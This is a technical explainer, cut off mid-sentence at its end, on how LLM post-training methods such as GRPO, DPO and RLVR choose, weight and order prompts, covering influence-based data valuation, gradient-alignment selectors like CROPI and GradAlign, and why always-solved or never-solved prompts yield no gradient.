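# Adaptive curricula and sampling schedules in RLHF and other language-model post-training

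## Post-training, sampling and curricula: the basic ideas

Post-training is all the training a language model undergoes after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. Post-training turns it into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. Engineers must choose which prompts, comparisons and tasks the model trains on, in what proportions and in what order. The simplest policy is uniform sampling, which draws every training item with equal probability throughout training. Any other policy is a schedule, which engineers can either fix beforehand or adjust during training based on measurements of the model.

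The choice matters more now that post-training takes so much compute. DeepSeek spent only about 5% of its compute on post-training for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces estimates by the firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which post-training rises from 5% of their compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

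### The stages of post-training

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets it out in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on roughly ten thousand prompts paired with good responses. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but now predicts the tokens of the response given the prompt. This mostly teaches it the question-and-answer format.

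The next step is to train a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a copy of the language model learns from these comparisons to give any response a single score. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step.

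The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The language model writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Since the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

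*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto language models. The *policy* is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token. A *rollout* is one complete response that the policy generates during training. The *reward* is the score given to the response, typically only at its end. The *advantage* is how much better the response did than expected for that prompt, and it sets the size and direction of the update.

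Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the reward at every token. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Once this ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

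Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, does without both the separate reward model and the rollouts. It trains directly on stored preference pairs. For a prompt $x$, let $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$. With a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_c) - d(y_r)]\big)$$

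where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how tightly the policy stays near the frozen copy. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin produces almost no gradient, so even with a fixed dataset and uniform sampling, the pull of each pair changes during training.

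For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so there is no need to model human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program, the *verifier*, as the source of reward. The name comes from Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024 that used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek R1 made large-scale RLVR the centre of the recipe. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models for separate domains and then merge their skills into one model, so the balance between domains is partly set during merging.

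### One training step

Most RLVR work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, whose training loop shows where a schedule can take effect.

At each step, a sampler draws a batch of prompts from a pool, which held about 144,000 mathematics questions in the DeepSeekMath run. Under uniform sampling, each question is equally likely to be selected, regardless of the policy's current ability. The policy then writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, 64 in that run. A reward model scores each rollout; in RLVR, a verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program converts these rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with the others in its group. It then updates the policy's parameters to make the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less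 likely. A rollout with zero advantage has neither effect. The next step repeats the process with new prompts and the updated policy.

The sampler chooses prompts before the computationally intensive step of generating rollouts. Lambert shows figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, in which the median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering. Prompts drawn with equal probability therefore use different amounts of computation, and a badly chosen software task can take as much time as dozens of short ones.

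GRPO needs no network to predict the reward, because the group supplies the expectation. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for one problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which add up to 0.75. Dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

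Once the model improves enough to get three of the four rollouts right, each correct rollout gets only +0.58, and the single failure gets −1.73. A correct answer still earns a reward of 1, but it now pushes the policy only a third as hard. If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step.

Implementations vary in the denominator. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant, which prevents division by zero when all rewards agree, and notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Some variants drop the division altogether, among them Dr. GRPO. Lambert explains the reason: a group with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages on such prompts. He adds that removing the division also turns down the signal from hard prompts with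 a single success, which may be among the most useful. For the group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 the conventions give:

| Calculation | Correct rollout | Each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, variance divided by 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, variance divided by 3 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out, comparison with the mean of the other three | +1.00 | −0.33 |

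The last two rows differ only by a constant factor of 4/3, which a change of learning rate can compensate for. Whether to divide matters more for scheduling because it changes how much weight prompts of different difficulty carry after sampling, so two runs with identical sampling can have different effective curricula.

### The parts of a schedule

A *data mixture* is the set of proportions in which different sources or kinds of task appear in training. Under uniform sampling, these proportions match those of the prompt pool, so the person who collected the data has in effect set the mixture. If a pool holds 90,000 mathematics prompts and 10,000 safety prompts, uniform sampling makes training 90% mathematics. For an even split, each safety prompt must be nine times as likely to be drawn as each mathematics prompt.

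Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, offer a description that fits nearly every schedule, from a hand-set mixture to a learned sampler. It has three parts: the unit that the schedule acts on, the signal that puts a value on each unit, and the rule that turns these values into sampling probabilities. In symbols, unit $z_i$ has the probability

$$q_i = \frac{h(r(z_i, s), c)}{\sum_j h(r(z_j, s), c)}$$

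where $r$ is the signal, $s$ is the state of training (above all the model's current parameters), $h$ is the rule, and $c$ tracks progress, for instance the number of steps so far.

A curriculum can use the single prompt as its unit and the failure rate as its signal, with a rule that samples prompts in proportion to that signal. If the current policy solves four prompts with probability 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, their failure rates are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, and their sampling probabilities are 5%, 20%, 25% and 50%. If the rule instead samples the two prompts with the highest failure rates equally often, the probabilities become 0, 0, 50% and 50%. Both rules give half the draws to a prompt that the policy never solves, and under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward those draws yield no update. The fault is in the signal, and replacing it with learnability, $p(1-p)$ for success rate $p$, would give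 that prompt a value of zero.

A schedule can act on single prompts, clusters of similar examples, whole domains or, for DPO, preference pairs. Larger units need fewer measurements, since a schedule over ten domains has ten numbers to estimate, while a schedule over individual examples may have a hundred thousand. But all the examples in a domain must then share one sampling probability, so adjusting domain weights cannot remove a useless prompt from a useful domain.

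These parts also help to distinguish three operations that the literature often conflates. *Selecting* data means sampling some items with equal probability and the rest with probability zero. *Reweighting* allows any probabilities, so selection is a special case. *Ordering* determines how the probabilities change from one step to the next, and it can be combined with either of the others. Reweighting can also take place after sampling, by multiplying each item's contribution to the update by a weight. For a fixed pool, this gives the same expected gradient as sampling with those weights, but in reinforcement learning the two differ in how much computation they use, because a rollout with a weight of zero has already been generated.

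A *curriculum* is any rule for changing which data a model trains on over time. The word usually suggests a progression from easy to hard, and much of the older literature defines it that way. Xu and colleagues don't require that order, because different recent methods favour uncertain examples, prompts of intermediate difficulty or the skills that have recently improved most.

A curriculum is *static* if its signal and timetable are fixed before training and *adaptive* if either changes in response to the model. Strategic Ordering, a supervised fine-tuning method, is static. After one epoch (a full pass through the data) in random order, it presents examples in a fixed easy-to-hard order based on prompt length, attention or loss. EDCO is adaptive because it periodically re-ranks the examples by how uncertain the current model is about them and uses the top-ranked ones in the next phase.

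A schedule that measures the model only once, before training, is not adaptive. Many RLVR projects sample, say, 16 responses per prompt from the starting model and keep only the prompts it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This filter is specific to the model, but it isn't updated as success rates change during training. Repeating the measurement fixes this but requires more rollouts or more scoring, which a fair comparison with uniform sampling has to include.

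### Curriculum learning before 2022

The idea that the order of training examples matters came from teaching animals and people. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the first experiment to 1927, when dogs were taught a visual discrimination task with and without a curriculum. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) brought the term into machine learning for training that gradually introduces more concepts, and more complex ones. They hypothesized that such training converges faster and, when the loss surface has many local minima, finds better ones. This approach still required someone to decide which examples were easy. In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) instead selected the samples that were easy for the current model in each round, updated the model on them, and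 admitted more until all the data were in use. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* later noted that a predetermined curriculum ignores feedback from the learner, while a self-paced one ignores prior knowledge and is prone to overfitting. Teacher–student methods use a separate program to choose the training examples. According to the blog post *paper notes learning to teach* (2018), the teacher in *Learning to Teach* was a reinforcement-learning agent that picked training data for small image and text classifiers.

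Surveys of curriculum learning disagreed about how reliably it helps. *Curriculum Learning* (2021) reported consistent success and urged mainstream adoption, while *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) concluded that curricula help, "but not always". The largest controlled test, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. On each of two standard datasets, it combined 180 schedules for enlarging the training set with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. Many combinations beat the average ordinary run, but a search over hundreds of settings will produce such results by luck. When the baseline got a comparable number of attempts, no order or schedule was significantly better, and random order did as well as easy-first.

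Easy-first order did help when Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, and when they scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. At two of the noise levels, the best timetables in effect never used the mislabelled images, so the gain with noisy labels looks more like a result of selection than of ordering.

It is unclear which of these conditions post-training resembles. Human preference labels are noisy, which favours a curriculum, but RLVR can train on the same few prompts hundreds of times, which is closer to the setting where order made no difference. Wu and colleagues also scored every image before training began, so they tested only static curricula, and they warned against extending their results to dissimilar tasks. Reinforcement learning differs from their task in a way that directly affects sampling. An image classifier trains on the same labelled image each time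 it is sampled, whereas a language model in RLVR trains on rollouts that the current policy generates for each prompt.

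## How the value of a training example at a given moment is measured

An adaptive schedule needs an estimate of how valuable each example is to the model at the current point in training. The most direct definition is a counterfactual comparison between the final model and the one that training would have produced if a single step had skipped the example. If the second model performs worse, the example was valuable at that step. An example that is very valuable at step 100 may have no value at step 10,000.

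Nobody can repeat a training run for every example, so researchers approximate the comparison with gradients. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. The classical tool is the influence function, which scores a training example $z$ against a validation example $v$:

$$F(z, v) = \nabla \ell(\theta, v)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

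Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the final parameters, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around $\theta$. Every term is evaluated at the end of training, so two identical copies of an example get the same score even if the model saw one in the first step and the other in the last. This is reasonable when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and training reaches it, because the order of the data then doesn't affect the result. Language models meet neither condition, and a score that ignores timing can't help decide when to use an example.

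### Influence along one training run

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, work instead with a trajectory-specific leave-one-out score, a definition that goes back to Hara and colleagues in 2019. For an example $z$ in the batch at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, it is

$$\text{TSLOO}^{(t)}(z; v) = \ell(\theta'_T, v) - \ell(\theta_T, v)$$

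where $\theta_T$ are the final parameters of the actual run and $\theta'_T$ those of a run that omits $z$ at step $t$ but otherwise uses the same batches in the same order. A positive score means that omitting the example raises the validation loss, so the example helped. The approximation is

$$\text{TSLOO}^{(t)}(z; v) \approx \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, v)^\top \left[ \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

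The expression is easiest to read from the right. The term $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ is the example's gradient when the model trained on it, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far that gradient moved the parameters. The product in brackets carries this displacement through every later step. The identity matrix $I$ alone would leave the displacement unchanged, and $\eta_k H_k$ corrects for the curvature of the loss on batch $k$. The term $\nabla \ell(\theta_T, v)$ converts the remaining displacement into a change in validation loss. Only this term depends on $v$. Wang and colleagues call the rest the *data value embedding* of the example. Once they have computed it, they can score the example against any validation item with one dot product.

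A model with one parameter shows how timing changes an example's effect. Let the learning rate be 0.5, the curvature of the loss 1 and the example's gradient 1. If the model uses the example in the last step, leaving it out changes the final parameter by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If three more steps follow, each multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the same update changes the final parameter by only 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625, an eighth as much.

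The toy example holds the gradient at 1, but gradients are often much larger early in training, and an early gradient of 8 would exactly offset the effect of the three later steps. A real model also has many directions with different curvatures. With a curvature of 0.01, three steps would leave 0.4925 of the original 0.5, and with negative curvature the difference would grow. The toy example also tracks only the change in the parameter, not whether that change improves anything. Even the full formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each parameter's update. Wang and colleagues treat plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam.

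The derivation also shows that an example's influence fades when later examples have similar gradients. An early document about quantum computing hardly affects the final model if many others follow, because the model learns much the same thing from them, but its influence lasts if there are very few others. The value of an example therefore depends on the rest of the schedule as well as on the model's current state.

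Wang and colleagues checked the approximation on handwritten digits, using a network small enough to retrain with individual examples left out. Their estimates correlated strongly with the differences measured by retraining, while influence-function scores correlated only very weakly. No one has made the same check on a large language model, because the retraining would take too much compute.

### How value changed during pretraining

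Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a small open language model, which they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The average influence of a batch on the final model was very high for a short time at the start, while the loss was falling fast. It then stayed low for a long period before rising gradually towards the end.

The one-parameter example helps explain this shape. The first batches had such large gradients that much of their effect survived all the later training. The middle batches had smaller gradients, and the many steps after them reduced their effect. The last batches had few steps after them to reduce their effect. Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate, so if a run lowers its learning rate towards the end, the late rise in actual effect is smaller than in their curve.

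They also tested whether the phases matter for choosing data. Their selector filled each batch with examples whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of a validation batch, which takes a lot of computation at every step. Selecting only in the first phase, less than 4% of training, and sampling at random afterwards gave about half the gain of selecting throughout. Selecting in both the early and the late phase gave nearly all of that gain.

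An average over batches can hide examples whose effect changes direction. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that networks learn in stages and that an example can help in one stage and do harm in the next. They measure influence at a checkpoint by sampling many slightly different versions of the model around it and observing whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. Near a transition, some of the sampled versions belong to the old stage and some to the new one. This adds a term to the covariance of the two losses:

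$$\pi_U \pi_V (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

where $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the shares of the two stages and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in stage $U$. The product of the shares peaks at 0.25 when they are equal and falls to 0.09 at a 90–10 split. Influence should therefore spike in the middle of a transition, most of all for the examples on which the two stages differ most.

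Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a small linear network that learns facts about living things, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, training on *dog* helped the network with *sparrow*, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on *dog* made it worse at *sparrow*. Retraining without *dog* gave the same pattern. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when the example's measured influence was highest.

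In Pythia models, the influence of tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the text on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps. It peaked around step 30,000 and then declined, in line with earlier findings on when these models learn to continue repeated patterns. In a further experiment, which came close to testing a curriculum, giving these patterns extra weight just as the ability began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

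Methods that add up an example's influence over a whole run can hide changes in its sign. If an example lowers a loss by 2 units in one stage and raises it by 2 in another, its total is zero, the same as for an example that never had any effect. A schedule could benefit from the first example by including it only in the stage where it lowers the loss.

Both results come from next-token prediction or a toy network rather than RLHF, and the data don't change with the model's behavior. They show that the value of an example can depend heavily on timing, but they don't establish that RLHF has the same three phases or that its first 4% needs special care. Post-training also starts from a pretrained model, which is well past the large gradients of a randomly initialized network.

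### When the model generates its own training data

The trajectory-specific score assumes that the run without the example uses the same later batches. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning because omitting a rollout slightly changes the policy, which then generates different rollouts at the next step, and these get different rewards and change the policy again. Suppose a model happens to find a new way of solving a problem in one rollout out of a hundred. Training on that rollout makes the method more likely, so it appears more often in later batches and is reinforced there too. Much of the value of the first success comes from these later successes, which the formula leaves out.

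Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, call this a circular dependency between data and model. Response sampling is random and discrete, so one cannot simply differentiate through it, and they warn that the error from ignoring the dependency may compound exponentially over rounds. Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning usually has no fixed validation set against which to judge an update, a point Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*.

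Hu and colleagues avoid the circularity by asking a narrower question. PPO alternates between collecting a buffer of rollouts and updating the policy on it. Within one such round the data are fixed, so they measure only how each rollout in the buffer contributes to that round's update. Their target for RLHF is

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\hat{A}(x,y)\right]$$

where the average runs over the prompts $x$ and responses $y$ in the buffer, and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage at the last token. The score of a rollout is the dot product of two gradients at the start of the round, that of $f$ and that of the PPO objective for the rollout alone. It is positive if training on this rollout would push the policy the way the buffer as a whole pushes it.

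The buffer thus serves as its own validation set, which requires no extra sampling but works only if the buffer is accurate overall. In a simple grid game where Hu and colleagues could estimate the true advantages, the rollout records with the most negative scores tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. The score became unreliable in rounds where ordinary PPO was failing to improve.

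Iterative influence-based filtering adds one operation to PPO. After the policy fills the buffer, the algorithm scores every record, discards some or all of those with negative scores and updates the policy on the rest. The updated policy then fills the next buffer. On six standard control and navigation tasks, this method needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than PPO to match PPO's best result, while random filtering did worse than no filtering. Discarding every record with a negative score often removed too many, because the effects of individual records don't simply add up. The best fraction of these records to discard ranged from half in easy tasks to a sixteenth in the hardest, and the results above use the best setting for each task.

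For RLHF, Hu and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write less toxic text. The model wrote 30-token continuations of the openings of potentially toxic passages, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Filtering removed about half of the rollouts. Averaged over three runs, a round took 45 seconds with filtering, including about 2 seconds for scoring, compared with 88 seconds without it. The filtered runs matched ordinary PPO's reward in 33% of the rounds and 17% of the training time. They then converged at a higher reward in about half the rounds and a quarter of the time that PPO took, hence the reported fourfold speed-up. Toxicity also fell further than with PPO on a separate test set scored by a different classifier.

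That saving depends on how much of the training time is spent on updates. With 30-token responses, generating and scoring took under 2 of the 88 seconds, so halving the updates nearly halved the total time. Reasoning models write far longer responses. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed a model of 1.5 billion parameters with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and measured 320 seconds for a batch of rollouts and 36 for the gradient computation. With one update per batch, discarding half of the rollouts after generating them would save only about 5% of the time, so any larger benefit would have to come from better updates.

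Later methods apply similar filters to other kinds of post-training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses influence scores in PPO to remove rollouts whose reasoning looks spurious, even though the final answer may be correct. Jia and colleagues also cover GRPO and DPO, and drop any item whose gradient has a negative dot product with the average gradient of its mini-batch. This rule relies on the majority being right, but a single extreme item can reverse the direction of the average. If four gradients along one direction are 1, 1, 1 and −4, their average is −0.25, so the rule keeps the −4 and drops the other three. Jia and colleagues call the underlying effect self-protection and also offer a version that compares each item with the average of the others, which would drop all four here.

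### Choosing prompts by gradient alignment

Other methods score whole prompts instead of single rollouts and train only on the highest-scoring prompts. They rely on the same first-order argument, that a small step on prompt A improves performance on prompt B if their gradients point in similar directions. They differ in which reference direction they use, how often they measure it, and whether measuring it requires new rollouts.

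Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAlign*, use the training set itself as the reference. After a short warm-up run, they give each pair of prompts the score

$$S_{ij} = p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\cos(g_i, g_j)$$

where $g_i$ is the policy gradient for prompt $i$ and $p_i$ its success rate, and they keep the prompts with the highest average score. The cosine compares directions only. Li and colleagues leave out the length of the gradient because it shrinks as responses get longer, which would favour prompts with short answers. In its place they put learnability, a cheap proxy for how much a prompt can teach. They score the prompts only once, so the schedule is static from then on.

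On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 77.5% after training on 1,000 selected problems, about 13% of the set. It scored 77.0% after training on all of them and 75.6% after training on 1,000 random ones. With a harder pool of 17,000 problems and a 3-billion-parameter model, the 1,000 selected problems averaged 42.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 34.8% for random selection and 44.9% for the full pool. Measuring the problems to select them took 8.9 hours on one GPU, even though Li and colleagues used the gradient of just one correct rollout per prompt. Training then took 2.4 hours, compared with 42.3 hours for the full pool. Using all the rollouts raised the selection time to 22.8 hours and the average to 43.3%.

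CROPI, a method from Zhu and colleagues, updates its ranking of prompts during training without generating new rollouts. Before training, the starting model writes several responses to every prompt. At later checkpoints, CROPI computes gradients for the current policy on these old responses, weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its original one. This approximation holds only while the policy stays close to the starting model. After 200 steps, the approximate gradient had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the true one for 40 of 50 test prompts. Every 100 or 200 steps, CROPI ranks the prompts by how similar their gradients are to the average gradient of a small validation set and trains on the top 10%.

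With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer steps than training on all the data. Selection added 1.2 hours to every 5.2 hours of training, which brought the advantage in elapsed time down to 2.17 times. The differences in accuracy are much smaller:

| Selection method, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 69.4% |
| Random 10%, redrawn at each phase | 68.0% |
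| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.7% |
| Top 10% by learnability, chosen once | 69.1% |
| Top 10% by influence, re-ranked at each phase (CROPI) | 70.3% |

In longer runs, CROPI peaked at 71.05% and ordinary GRPO at 70.17%. When accuracy rises this slowly, a lead of less than a point can correspond to hundreds of steps, so the speed-up sounds more impressive than the accuracy gain. Comparing the two influence rows is more informative because they differ only in whether the ranking was updated as the model trained. Selecting examples once by influence did no better than selecting them once by learnability, which needs no gradients. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a learnability ranking updated on the same schedule, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from gradients and how much from updating the ranking.

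CROPI's validation prompts also came from the test benchmarks. The final scores exclude these prompts, but the selector still had information about the target that ordinary training lacked. Another weakness comes from the old rollouts. If the starting model always failed on a prompt, its stored responses give a gradient of zero for the whole run, so CROPI can never select that prompt, even once the policy can solve it.

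In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) generate new rollouts instead. In each round, the current policy answers up to 200 trusted validation problems and 5,120 candidates, and they keep the 1,280 candidates whose gradients best match the average validation gradient. They report about 65% extra computation, although the rollout counts they list imply closer to 52%. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the expected length of a prompt's gradient but not its direction, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

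GradAlign was tested in three difficult settings. In one, the rewards for half of the prompts were replaced with coin flips. In another, only about 12% of the pool came from the target task, an arithmetic game. The third used a large collection of problems from the web, many of them too easy to be useful. The table shows average test accuracy (%) after equal numbers of training steps.

| Setting | Random | Success rate nearest 50% | LearnAlign | GradAlign |
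|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rewards random | 37.2 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Few prompts from the target task | 10.4 | 15.2 | 28.2 | 34.0 |
| Problems from the web | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 47.1 |

The first row shows how a measure of difficulty can fail. Prompts with random rewards succeed half the time, so they look ideally difficult, and they made up more than 80% of what the 50% rule selected. Their gradients have no consistent direction, so they made up only 18% of GradAlign's selection at the start and 30% after 100 steps. On the web problems, which most resemble ordinary practice, GradAlign gained only 2.1 points over random selection, and it used more computation for the same number of steps. Yang and colleagues argue that random selection would not have caught up with more training, because its accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks fell after step 120.

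All of this depends on a validation set that represents the model's intended use. Ten problems were enough for GradAlign to reach 32.7% on the arithmetic game. Such a set is much harder to assemble for a general assistant, and the selector will not select for any ability the set leaves out.

### Whether the scores find the right rollouts

Better benchmark results don't prove that a score has identified which data taught the model a particular behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradient methods could make this identification by planting a behaviour with a known cause. During GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received a bonus for writing a certain nonsense word, but only in some rollouts from the first 200 steps. Nautiyal then checked whether the methods could identify the rollouts that had earned the bonus.

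The methods reached a precision of around 40%, where chance would give 9%, but they had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the planted behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The bonus created differences in reward within groups, and GRPO gives no gradient without such differences. Hu and colleagues' local approach found none of the planted rollouts, because it uses only recent data and the cause was much earlier in the run.

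Scores for individual rollouts were also unstable. After Nautiyal corrected for response fluency, gradient scores ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs. With new responses from the same checkpoint, the 62% fell to 53%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Nautiyal studied attribution, not selection, and a selector can be useful without tracing causes correctly. Still, the result suggests that selectors may beat uniform sampling largely by avoiding prompts that give no gradient. This can't fully explain GradAlign's gains. In web experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues first removed every prompt with a success rate below 20% or above 80%, and alignment still beat random selection from the remaining prompts by 0.2 to 4.2 points, depending on the benchmark.

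## Why prompts that are always or never solved give no gradient

Under GRPO, a prompt whose $G$ rollouts all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update. Every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage $A_i$ is zero. Before clipping, the prompt's contribution to the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G}\,(A_1 g_1 + A_2 g_2 + \dots + A_G g_G)$$

where the vector $g_i$ is the change of parameters that makes the tokens of rollout $i$ more likely. Since an advantage multiplies every term, the whole sum is zero. This holds whether every reward is 1 or every reward is 0, so GRPO treats a problem that the model has mastered exactly like one that it cannot begin to solve.

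Researchers call these zero-variance prompts. *LEEPS* (2026) applies the label to one group of responses at one training step. This usage is safer because the same prompt may produce both correct and incorrect responses the next time the sampler draws it.

Only the gradient from the reward disappears, so if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, that penalty still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested GRPO on 190 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When training used only these problems, the penalty dominated the updates and held the policy near its starting point instead of improving it.

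### How often a group is mixed

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | Mixed group, $G=8$ | Mixed group, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
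| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

At $p = 0.01$, the policy must generate about 13 groups of 8 on average, or 104 rollouts, to produce one group with a nonzero gradient. A larger group is more likely to have one, but takes more compute to generate.

The formula applies to single prompts and can mislead when applied to a pool's average success rate. If a model always solves half the problems in a pool and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 0.5, but no group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

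Zero-variance prompts are common in practice. Le, Jeon and colleagues (*No Prompt Left Behind*, 2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model on a harder set of 17,000 problems. Between 30% and 99% of the prompts in a batch had zero variance. For the smaller model, the share rose during training as it learned to solve more of the problems on every attempt. The larger model started by solving fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch. Generating rollouts took about half the time of each training step, so much of that time went to rollouts the update could not use.

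### Learnability and expected improvement

Learnability, $p(1-p)$, is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward and half the probability that two rollouts for the same prompt receive different rewards. Two theoretical results connect learnability to how much a model can improve, but both are weaker than their summaries suggest.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, start from the fact that a small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the expected reward $J$ by about $\eta\|\nabla J\|^2$. When the advantage is the reward minus its expected value, they show that

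$$\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\textstyle\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t|q,o_{<t})\big\|^2\Big]\; p(1-p)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and $o_t$ is token $t$ of the response. The first factor measures how sensitive a response's probability is to the parameters. Their proof assumes that the reward comes only at the end and that certain products of gradients and advantages are uncorrelated. In this simple case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound without the second assumption. Because the bound is an upper limit, low learnability guarantees a small improvement for a given first factor, but high learnability does not guarantee a large one.

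Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, present a lower bound, which would be the more useful kind. They consider training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ and compare the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ with $\pi^*$, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. Their bound is

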